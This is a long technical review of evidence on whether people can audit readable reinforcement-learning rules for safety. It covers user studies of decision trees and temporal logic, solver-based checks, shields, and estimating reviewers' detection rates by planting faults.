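Most user studies of readable policies test whether people can predict what the policy will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart. The controllers were a decision tree, a list of rules to try in order, and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants worked out what each controller would do in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable it was. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The main results are ratings and completion times, so they don't show how often participants predicted the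 right action.

Paleja and colleagues scored 34 participants on how well they could calculate what a highway driving controller would do, using a tree, the same rules written as a paragraph, and a network. Participants did this three times per format, giving an acceleration and a lane change each time, so the top score for each format was six. They scored higher with the tree than with the network, and were much faster with the tree or the paragraph than with the network. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or rated interpretability.

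Participants didn't improve with practice, and were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three attempts. Paleja and colleagues suggest that participants got tired, or that the first questions were easier because there were fewer cars around. If only a few calculations tired them, fatigue would be a serious problem for anyone reading a tree with hundreds of rules. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it.

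Their abstract says that users found the trees "quicker to validate" than networks. In this study, users validated a model by calculating its output and did not have to say whether the car was driving safely.

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these studies, with 231 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants watched eight-second clips of a simulated car on a highway and, after each clip, chose the car's next actions from five options. They answered four questions without an explanation of the policy and four with one. Each person saw the explanation in only one of four formats: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, a text description, or a simplified and indented version of the text.

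The tree worked best overall. Tambwekar and colleagues estimate that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. They also calculated a score that took confidence into account. A correct answer earned between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on how sure the participant was, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it, so someone who went from certain and wrong to certain and right on one question would gain 2 points. Compared with people who had the simplified text, people with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher.

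Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. Asking reviewers which format they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one for an audit. The ranking reversed among people with little programming experience, and those given the simplified text scored about 2.2 points higher than those given the tree. The program discouraged some, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task.

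Before the questions, each participant watched a one-minute video of the car either reaching the finish line or crashing. The same policy drove the car in both videos. People who saw the crash reported a less favourable attitude in the survey afterwards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of trust or usefulness, or in how well they predicted the car's actions. A safety reviewer should care a great deal about a crash, but these participants had no reason to because their task was to predict the car's next move.

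A newer study is less informative than its size suggests. *ReShap* describes a test in which 50 people used a decision tree to infer the next move of an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they would fully rely on its decisions. An appendix charts accuracy, response times and trust ratings but doesn't discuss the results.

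The appendix also makes it unclear which tree participants saw. Its questions each give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. But the printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and all the values in the paper's worked example for this tree are below 12. A participant given only the listed values couldn't take the first step, unless the missing values were meant to be zero. The questions may have been written for an earlier version of the tree.

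Even with matching questions, the test would have had little to do with safety, because the tree's features have no names. A participant could answer every question correctly without knowing whether the chosen move takes Ms. Pac-Man towards a ghost, so high trust would be a bad sign.

### What "accessible to non-experts" could mean

Araballi and colleagues describe their fuzzy rules for the lander as intuitive even to non-experts. This is probably true if it means that people can understand the individual words, since most adults know what "altitude is low" means.

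The evidence is mixed on whether non-experts can use readable rules to predict what a controller will do. People can trace small decision trees, and they do it better than with a neural network. But the format that worked best for programmers wasn't the best for people with little programming experience. None of these studies tested fuzzy rules, which take more arithmetic to trace. Neither experts nor non-experts could predict the controller's actions from the four printed lander rules, because too many numbers are missing.

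"Accessible" could also mean that non-experts can tell whether the rules are safe. Studies that test whether people can predict a rule's output can't support this claim, because a participant who correctly calculates a thrust of 0.2 gets full marks even if that thrust will crash the craft.

### Computer measurements in place of readers

User studies are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose replacing them with two automated measurements. They rewrite each policy as plain Python code with every calculation spelled out. The time the code takes to choose an action is their proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and its size in bytes is their proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

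Running time and size can give different rankings of readability, because a large tree takes a long time to read but a single state follows only one path through it. Kohler and colleagues built about 40,000 policies for control tasks and video games. On the simpler control tasks, trees scored as more readable than neural networks by running time. By size, a network could score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Fuzzy rules would probably score badly on running time, since the program has to evaluate every rule in every state.

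Kohler and colleagues argue that their measurements of program length and speed lead to similar conclusions to earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. This makes the measurements reasonable stand-ins for simulatability, but they can't detect a safety fault. If someone changed the invented craft's LOW rule from a thrust of 0.9 to 0.1, the program would be just as long and run just as fast.

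### Judging whether rules are safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked people to judge safety directly, to test the common claim that people can easily check rules written in formal logic. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses what must always be true, or must become true at some point, within a stated time. For example, an STL rule could require a robot to reach a flag within 20 steps and never enter an opponent's square.

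Each question showed a grid set up for a game of capture the flag, with a set of rules for the blue team's plans. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red agents. Some grids had no red agents, and in the others they stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a losing plan.

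The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that studies such logics. They learned the rules of the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

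Participants were usually right about valid rules, but they were usually wrong, and by a wider margin, about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept a rule set whether or not it is valid. The detection rate may be somewhat higher than the accuracy on the invalid rules, because participants who rejected them for the wrong reason also got no credit.

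Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose the rules require only that the robot reach the flag within 10 steps and be home within 20. A reader traces a route around the red agent, sees that it satisfies both rules and wins, and answers "valid". The rules also allow a route straight through the red agent's square, but the reader never considers it because it is an obviously bad route.

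A reviewer of extracted rules could easily make the same mistake. Lander Rule 10 turns the engine off to let a tilted craft realign, which sounds sensible only if the craft has room to fall. A reader who pictures a craft high above the ground will approve the rule without considering one that is about to land.

#### English, trees and experience

Siu and colleagues showed some rule sets as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English version, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so the notation alone doesn't explain their difficulty.

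The rule sets were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols each. Participants did slightly worse on the more complicated ones, but the trend wasn't significant. Siu and colleagues note that rules for all but the simplest mobile robots would be more complicated than these.

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and scores varied a lot among the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar. These 13 were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. If expert reviewers behave the same way, their confidence won't show which of their approvals need to be rechecked.

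In a 2024 follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic*, Siu and other researchers tried active learning, in which people do exercises instead of only reading. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the exercises did not change it significantly, with or without feedback.

#### How far this applies to extracted rules

These were specifications, not rules extracted from a policy, and few of the participants had relevant expertise.

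| | Capture-the-flag rules | Lunar lander rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules do | limit which plans are allowed | choose the thrust in each state |
| What the reader has to check | every allowed plan from one starting position | every state, or every flight from every starting position |
| Length | 17 to 49 symbols | 544 numbers |
| Share that fail | half | unknown |
| Intended reader | anyone who has learned the game | a domain expert |

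Extracted rules are easier to check in two respects than a specification, which may allow thousands of courses of events. From a given start, and without random disturbances, a policy produces only one, and the reader can trace it step by step. Checking a state-action property is also easier than checking whether a whole plan wins.

In other respects the lander's rules are harder, because they contain far more numbers, the motion is continuous, and the reader has to consider every starting position. The participants' lack of expertise may also matter less than it seems, because the game takes only minutes to learn and requires no specialist knowledge. An aerospace engineer would know much more than a layperson about landing a spacecraft, but might be just as likely to stop checking the rules after imagining one good landing.

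The share of unsafe rule sets could also matter. Participants approved too many rule sets when half were invalid. Reviewers who mostly see sound rules might approve even more readily, although they would also have more to lose than the participants, who stood to lose 67 cents.

#### Earlier studies of formal rules

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with claims about interpretability or transparency. Of the 25 papers that claimed people could interpret their specifications, none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

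The few earlier experiments all tested people with at least some training. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists who knew Z, a formal specification language, often reasoned by everyday habit. For example, they treated a rule as relevant because it used the same words as the question. When a specification referred to familiar real-world things, they reasoned about those things instead of the text. Plain terms such as "low" and "fast" might have the same effect on a reviewer. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

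Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer got better results with students on a formal methods course, who interpreted symbols in Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. The scores fell as the questions moved from recognising notation to working out consequences, which is most of what a safety audit involves.

Ben Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers an easier task, deciding whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag study, partly because there were only two possible answers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of the same bias. In all three rounds, participants were right significantly more often than wrong about sequences that satisfied the formula, but in one round this was not true for sequences that violated it.

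### Seeing the model can make errors harder to notice

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes, as Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its estimates. Those who saw a formula with two variables were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw the formula were less able to notice and correct a large error on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

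Knowledge of the subject helps experts notice unsafe advice, but they may not use the explanations that come with it. In a 2024 experiment by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, 19 intensive-care doctors made prescribing decisions in a simulated ward after an AI system gave them safe or unsafe recommendations with explanations. Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd. They didn't look longer at the explanations for unsafe recommendations, which suggests that they relied on their own medical knowledge instead of checking the system's reasoning.

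### Faults that people did find

The best-known example of experts rejecting a learned rule is also from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

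Rich Caruana and colleagues retold the case in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it had learned from the same data and might contain the same error, as well as others nobody had seen. Araballi and colleagues hope for this kind of result, but the asthma rule was unusually easy to catch. It had one condition and contradicted something every doctor knows. The doctors didn't need to combine it with other rules or work out what would happen next.

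AI researchers have also found faults by inspecting an agent's reasoning. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft 2. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers to attack each other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts the next two waves of fighting for different choices by both players. This gives a tree of about 3,000 possible outcomes, far too many to read.

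Five people who had worked on the agent, three software developers and two designers, spent about four hours looking for faults. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost and went to the moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply, or where its estimates differed widely between actions. They found several errors:

- The agent expected a damaged base to regain health, which the game doesn't allow.
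- It expected the opponent to have soldiers of a type that the opponent had no building to produce.
- It predicted that one of its bases would be destroyed, which ends the game, but went on to plan another move and gave itself a chance of winning.

The team then wrote a script to search all the predictions from six lost games for the first error. In four of the games, the agent made this error in its last decision before losing. Some predicted health gains were above 10%, enough to mislead the agent in a close game.

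This is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The five had built the agent, and they knew where to look because the games had already gone wrong. They also examined predicted situations, which they could compare with the rules of the game, whereas a reviewer of IF-THEN rules has to imagine the situations first. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, so the study gives no detection rate. Lam and colleagues compare an unguided search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

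#### Reviewing one's own rules

A study of security settings comes closer to giving a detection rate. In *Policy by Example*, Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues (2017) asked eight graduate students from a security research lab to decide what data their phones could send where. A typical decision was whether a photo of a whiteboard taken at work could go to the student's personal cloud storage. The students described 246 situations and chose "allow" or "deny" for five destinations in each, making 1,230 decisions in total.

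Three months later, the students reviewed their decisions in a spreadsheet and found 16 errors. A program called PyBE then compared each decision with those for the most similar situations and suggested a change if most of them differed. For example, if a student usually blocked files created at home from going to an employer's cloud but allowed memos, PyBE would suggest blocking memos too. With its help, the students found another 80 errors.

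| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by hand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Further errors found with the program | 0 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 2 | 13 | 80 |

Reading alone therefore caught 16 of the 96 known errors, or 17%. The true share could be lower, because the program stopped after 15 suggestions for each student and destination and may have missed some errors. It could be higher if students accepted some suggestions just to be agreeable, although they had to confirm that the original decision was wrong. Students also did the assisted review second, so some of its success may come from taking another look.

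These rules were about as easy to audit as rules can be. Each had a few plain words and a yes-or-no action, and none involved physics or a sequence of events. The reviewers had security training and had written the rules themselves. Even so, they missed most of the errors. One explanation is that each decision looks reasonable alone, and the mistake only shows when someone compares it with similar decisions.

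The students also had trouble stating their priorities in general terms. They ranked the labels on their data by importance so that PyBE could predict decisions for new situations. Of its 141 wrong predictions, 79 came from rankings that contradicted what the students wanted in specific cases. One student had refused to send work data to personal storage in eight of nine examples, yet ranked work data below personal data. An expert who writes a safety requirement for a controller could make a similar mistake, and the audit would then test the rules against the wrong requirement.

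### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured how many planted faults domain experts find in rules extracted from a control policy. The prediction studies didn't cover safety. Siu and colleagues asked about safety and knew the right answers, but they used specifications rather than extracted rules, and most of their readers were untrained. Lam and colleagues had expert reviewers but no count of the faults present. The students in the security study were checking their own preferences.

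Trees suitable for such an experiment already exist. Paleja and colleagues trained several small trees to drive on a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 and counted unsafe lane changes over ten drives. Two of the trees had four leaves each, but one made 30 unsafe lane changes and the other made none. Neither caused a collision or braked hard, and their average rewards were fairly close, at 859 and 911. An experimenter could show both trees to road-safety engineers, without the results, and ask which one they would allow on the road.

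## What would make an expert audit work better?

Asking engineers to choose between two driving trees would measure how well they do when they simply read rules. A solver can do the searching and the arithmetic that such reading demands, which leaves the expert with the parts that need knowledge of the physical system:

1. The expert writes down the hazards before seeing any rule.
2. An engineer turns each hazard into an exact property, and the expert checks it against concrete cases.
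3. A solver searches the complete rules for violations.
4. The expert judges each counterexample, and the model of the system that produced it.
5. Developers correct what was wrong, and the solver checks everything again.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, most of them on other kinds of system.

### Writing down the hazards first

An expert who starts with the rules will tend to think of the situations they mention. None of the four printed lander rules mentions a descent, so a reader might never consider a fast one. Someone who had already written "the engine is off when the craft is low and falling fast" would look for a rule that prevents this and find none.

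Safety engineers often make such lists with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), STPA looks for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. This suits extracted rules, which can be sensible one by one and still fail together. The analyst sets the boundaries of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and looks for their possible causes. STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types. For the invented craft, they might be:

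| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to act | The engine stays off when the craft is low and fast |
| It acts when it shouldn't | The engine fires after touchdown and lifts the craft again |
| It acts at the wrong time | At 20 metres per second, braking starts at 20 metres instead of 33 |
| It acts for the wrong length of time | The engine stops while the craft is still falling fast |

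The case for listing hazards first is indirect. In the Lincoln Laboratory study, people seem to have accepted rules after imagining one good outcome. If they had to list hazards in advance, they would have to consider some bad outcomes as well.

### Turning hazards into properties

Suppose the engine may be off only above 50 metres. An engineer might write this as "IF the height is above 50 THEN the engine may be off". At 10 metres the IF part is false, so the statement counts as true whatever the engine does. The solver would find no violation in a controller that lets the vehicle fall to the ground with its engine off. The correct version is "IF the engine is off THEN the height is above 50".

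A domain expert may not notice the difference between these sentences, but can easily say whether the engine should be off at 10 metres. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a tool that finds such test cases automatically. A language model translates a requirement into logic five times, and an SMT solver looks for a situation that one version allows and another forbids. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced conflicting versions. For example, one requirement set a limit for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and a second limit for "200 to 400", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200.

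The tool then has the language model reword the requirement until all five translations match, and shows the result to the user. In a safety audit, the expert should choose the requirement's meaning before the model rewords it, because five matching translations can all be wrong.

A solver can also catch properties that no controller could violate. If someone defines "fast" as over 200 metres per second and the craft never exceeds 60, every rule set will pass. Hall and Eiers use the solver to check whether a property's IF part can ever be true.

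Hall and Eiers's check for redundant requirements shows why a person should review the results. One requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in the dialysis machine's venous line falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The solver flagged the alarm as redundant because it never sounds if the machine meets the second requirement. But the alarm is meant for cases when the machine fails to meet that requirement. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to take a closer look.

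### Judging counterexamples and repairing the rules

The solver needs the complete rules, including the spreads and formulas that the lander's printout leaves out. To check a trajectory property, it also needs a model of how the system moves. If the solver runs out of time or memory, the auditor should record the property as undecided, not as passed.

A counterexample may reveal a mistake in the requirement or the model rather than in the rules. Suppose the solver finds a case where the invented craft has its engine off at 19 metres while falling at 10.1 metres per second. This violates the earlier requirement for a thrust of at least 0.7 when low and fast, but the craft still has plenty of room to brake, so the expert may decide that the requirement is too strict. If the solver finds a case where the craft falls at 90 metres per second, the expert may know that it can't reach that speed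 and correct the model.

Concrete counterexamples seem to help a lot with repairs, although the best figures come from a language model, not from people. Hall and Eiers asked a language model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked each answer, and the model had up to five chances to correct a wrong one.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
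|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| The answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| Which requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

First-attempt accuracy was 46% to 54% in all four conditions, so the feedback explains most of the difference. People may respond differently, but it would make sense for an audit report to list both the suspicious rules and the states in which the controller fails.

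In the Pong case, a person used the solver's counterexample to locate and repair the fault. After any repair, the solver should recheck every property, because changing one fuzzy rule affects every state where that rule fires. For example, more thrust in the LOW rule could stop the invented craft from crashing but leave it hovering. If the network will still control the system, developers have to retrain it, extract new rules and repeat the audit.

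### Using symmetry to find faults

Recognising that two situations call for similar actions can be easier than listing everything that could go wrong. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that uses this kind of knowledge and was tested on six levels of Pac-Man and five driving tasks.

LEGIBLE first records 600 runs of the policy. A rule-learning algorithm called RIPPER then finds conditions under which the policy usually takes an action (a positive rule) or avoids it (a negative rule). It favours conditions that strongly influence the policy's decisions, as estimated by another program, LIME. LEGIBLE discards rules that are less than 90% accurate or that apply less than 1% of the time. The 1% cutoff could remove rules for rare emergencies, as pruning a decision tree can.

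One negative rule from Pac-Man is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The user supplies the expected symmetry, which is that turning the whole situation by 90 degrees should turn the action too. Tappler and colleagues write one part of this as

⟨0, 2, 62, 64, =⟩

Here, 0 and 2 are the actions "go north" and "go east", and inputs 62 and 64 record whether the way is clear to the north and to the east, respectively. The equals sign means that input 64 in the turned situation must have the same value as input 62 in the original. LEGIBLE can therefore generate the rule "don't go east if there is a wall to the east", and matching rules for the other directions. In the driving tasks, it extends a rule about one nearby car to other cars, and turns a rule about moving left into one about moving right.

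LEGIBLE then runs the policy again and enforces the generalised rules:

- If the positive rules that apply all prescribe the same action, the agent must take it.
- Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks every action that an applicable negative rule forbids, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest estimated future reward.
- If all actions are blocked, it picks one at random.

LEGIBLE reports a weakness in the policy if enforcing the rules significantly raises the average reward. In two Pac-Man levels, it found one by enforcing the rule "don't go north if there is no food and a wall to the north" and its equivalents for the other three directions. The policies had learned only versions of this rule with extra conditions, and sometimes wasted moves by walking into walls.

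In the Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. The driving results are less convincing. LEGIBLE's rate ranged from 5% to 16%, while random rules reached 24% and did better in three of the five tasks. The significance threshold was 0.05, so up to about one in 20 rule sets with no real effect could pass by chance. The 5% result, from the standard highway task, may therefore be noise.

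Combining the most useful rule sets gave clearer improvements. The table shows average rewards for four of the 11 tasks:

| Task | Policy alone | With rules enforced | After twice as much training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-size level without capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 42 | 110 | 69 |
| Fast highway | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

These gains are in reward, and a weakness found this way need not be a safety violation. To use LEGIBLE in an audit, developers could count crashes instead. The lunar lander has an obvious symmetry, since swapping left and right should reverse the side thrust. But a symmetry test would not catch a fault present on both sides, such as turning off the engine near the ground at any tilt. Tappler and colleagues also report that enforcing rules doesn't work well for networks trained with PPO, the method Araballi and colleagues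 used.

The mined rules helped explain a fault that people had already seen. While watching games, Tappler and colleagues noticed that PPO policies recklessly chased ghosts that could kill them. On the small level, 78% of the rules from these policies had conditions about ghosts, as did 82% of the rules from policies trained with another algorithm, DQN. But only 21% of the PPO rules had a condition on whether a ghost was vulnerable, compared with 60% of the DQN rules. The PPO policies likely chased dangerous ghosts because they often didn't take vulnerability into account.

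### Explaining a shield instead of a policy

Experts could also audit a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions. A shield is computed from a model of the system, so what it blocks doesn't depend on how well anyone has understood the network. But it is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains such tables with small decision trees.

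They define the risk of a state s as the lowest probability of a safety violation within the next h steps that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of taking action a in that state is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The formula assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible after this one action. An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε, which the user chooses. This puts every state into one of four classes:

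- **Safe:** every action is safe.
- **Critical:** some actions are safe and others aren't.
- **Dangerous:** no action is safe, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** a violation has happened.

The shield allows only safe actions, except in dangerous states, where it allows the least risky one.

In their driving example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The driver asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed, and three trees give increasingly detailed answers. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree, which covers the states in that leaf, shows that only braking is safe because the gap is less than 5 metres. The Level 3 tree shows that if the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 and then hits the obstacle within two more steps, even if it brakes.

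Keeping the speed therefore has a risk of 1, and braking has a risk of 0 if the brakes always work. Suppose instead that the brakes have a 2% chance of failing on this step, in which case the car keeps its speed. The risk of braking is then 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, braking is safe and the state is critical, but with a threshold of 0.01, the state is dangerous. The user can't determine from the trees which threshold is acceptable.

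Rieder and colleagues measured how much smaller the trees are than the tables:

| Task | Table entries | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Average nodes in a Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
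| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. Splitting the tree into levels helps someone who asks about one situation, but not necessarily an auditor who wants to read everything. In the largest task, the Level 1 tree has 29 leaves, and each leaf for critical or dangerous states needs its own Level 2 tree. With 12 such leaves, the auditor would have to read about 600 nodes, which is more than the single tree contains.

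The Level 1 tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it has none of the mismatches that make extracted rules an unreliable guide to a network. The remaining risk is that the model itself is wrong. The small trees also depend on quantities that people defined for each task, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Rieder and colleagues used tree size to measure explainability and left testing with human readers to future work.

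### Explaining violations to people

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) did test its explanations on people. The method groups recorded states into clusters and draws a graph whose arrows show the actions that lead from one cluster to another. It also estimates each cluster's future reward and its risk of future safety violations. Neural networks learn these estimates from the agent's experience, so xSRL doesn't need a model of the system, but the risk estimates carry no guarantee. Developers can use the graph to find high-risk clusters, force the agent to take harmful actions there and see what goes wrong. They can then add a safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high.

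The 270 participants were students and people recruited online. They answered questions about an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. The questions covered what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without protection | Correct answers, agents with protection |
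|---|---|---|
| Estimates of reward and risk | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for the unsafe agents, where a safety reviewer would most need them. When asked which of two agents was safer, 70% to 90% of participants chose correctly with xSRL and 80% to 90% with the plain graph, depending on the type of protection. But they had already watched videos of the unprotected agent failing under attack and the protected one succeeding, so they may have relied on the videos rather than the explanations.

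The graphs also described the agents poorly. Participants answered best about the protected agents, but the graphs predicted only 32% to 34% of those agents' actions. People can therefore do well on questions about an explanation that gets most of the agent's actions wrong.

### Measuring an audit by planting faults

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting faults in rule sets and counting how many they find. Aerospace companies also need to estimate how well inspectors find cracks in parts. In one method, an inspector has to find every crack in 29 cracked specimens. NASA cites this number in its guidance on tests with fewer specimens, and ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains the statistics.

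Finding all 29 faults supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. If a reviewer's true rate were 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. With 28 faults, the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% cutoff.

A single miss weakens the result considerably. Finding 28 of 29 planted faults supports a detection rate of only about 85%, and with one miss, a reviewer needs to find 45 of 46 to support 90%. To support 99%, a reviewer would have to find 299 planted faults with no misses.

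The calculation assumes independent trials, but 29 faults in one rule set would not be independent. A reviewer who finds one may search the rest of the set more carefully, or notice that the faults look alike. A better test would put one fault in each of 29 rule sets and include at least as many clean sets, to count false alarms.

The result also applies only to faults of similar difficulty, so each type of fault needs its own test. ASTM describes detection rates by crack size, because large cracks are easier to find. A reviewer who finds 29 rules that plainly shut off the engine near the ground may still miss two rules that are unsafe only in combination.

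#### Two reviewers

If two independent reviewers each catch 60% of the faults, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. But reviewers often miss the same faults. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the faults that the first missed, together they catch 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%.

Planting known faults in the rules can show how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each misses 40 of 100 faults and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same faults, so the second reviewer would catch about 24 that the first missed. If they both miss 28, the second catches only 12. Reviewers who both tend to approve a rule after imagining one good landing would probably miss many of the same faults. Giving them different tasks might help, such as having one check the rules against a hazard list while the other looks at simulated flights.

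#### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A high detection rate means little if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Prosser (2023) describes this kind of problem in a reanalysis of crack-detection trials from the 1970s. The researchers had etched the cracks, which only one inspection method required, and the etching may have made other methods look better than they were. Every specimen had cracks, so the trials couldn't measure false alarms.

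One remedy is to base the planted faults on records of real ones. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected faults from public repositories of reinforcement-learning software and built a tool that plants similar ones. Hall and Eiers took four types of fault, including suppressed alarms and exceeded limits, from dialysis machine incident reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration. The testers also have to define what counts as finding a fault. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) reports that this definition can change which planted faults count as detected.

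Verified controllers are another source of examples. The original Pong tree has a real fault, and the repaired version has a proof of safety, so an experimenter could use one as a faulty example and the other as a clean one. These examples test only faults that a solver can find. In the procedure above, the expert's main job is to judge hazards, properties and models, so testers should plant errors in those as well. They could reverse an IF-THEN statement, overstate the engine's strength or delete a hazard from the list.

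High scores from automated tools may also overstate how well the tools would do in an audit. In another test, Hall and Eiers planted one defect in each of the 64 dialysis requirements, and their tool detected 63. But it did so by comparing each altered requirement with the original, which an auditor who receives only the faulty version does not have. A consistency check alone would have found nothing, because all 64 altered sets were free of contradictions, including one that required the machine to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold.

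### Letting language models help

Language models can already write many formal properties correctly, but their errors can be hard to see. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 software requirements, five times each, into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or eventually be true. On the first try, the models were right 63% to 83% of the time.

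About a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining one of its basic conditions badly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement, so an unsafe system could pass a solver's check. One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions. A model wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one does hold. This is the same mistake as in the engine example above. The test included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models probably do better, but this kind of error would be just as hard for a reader to notice.

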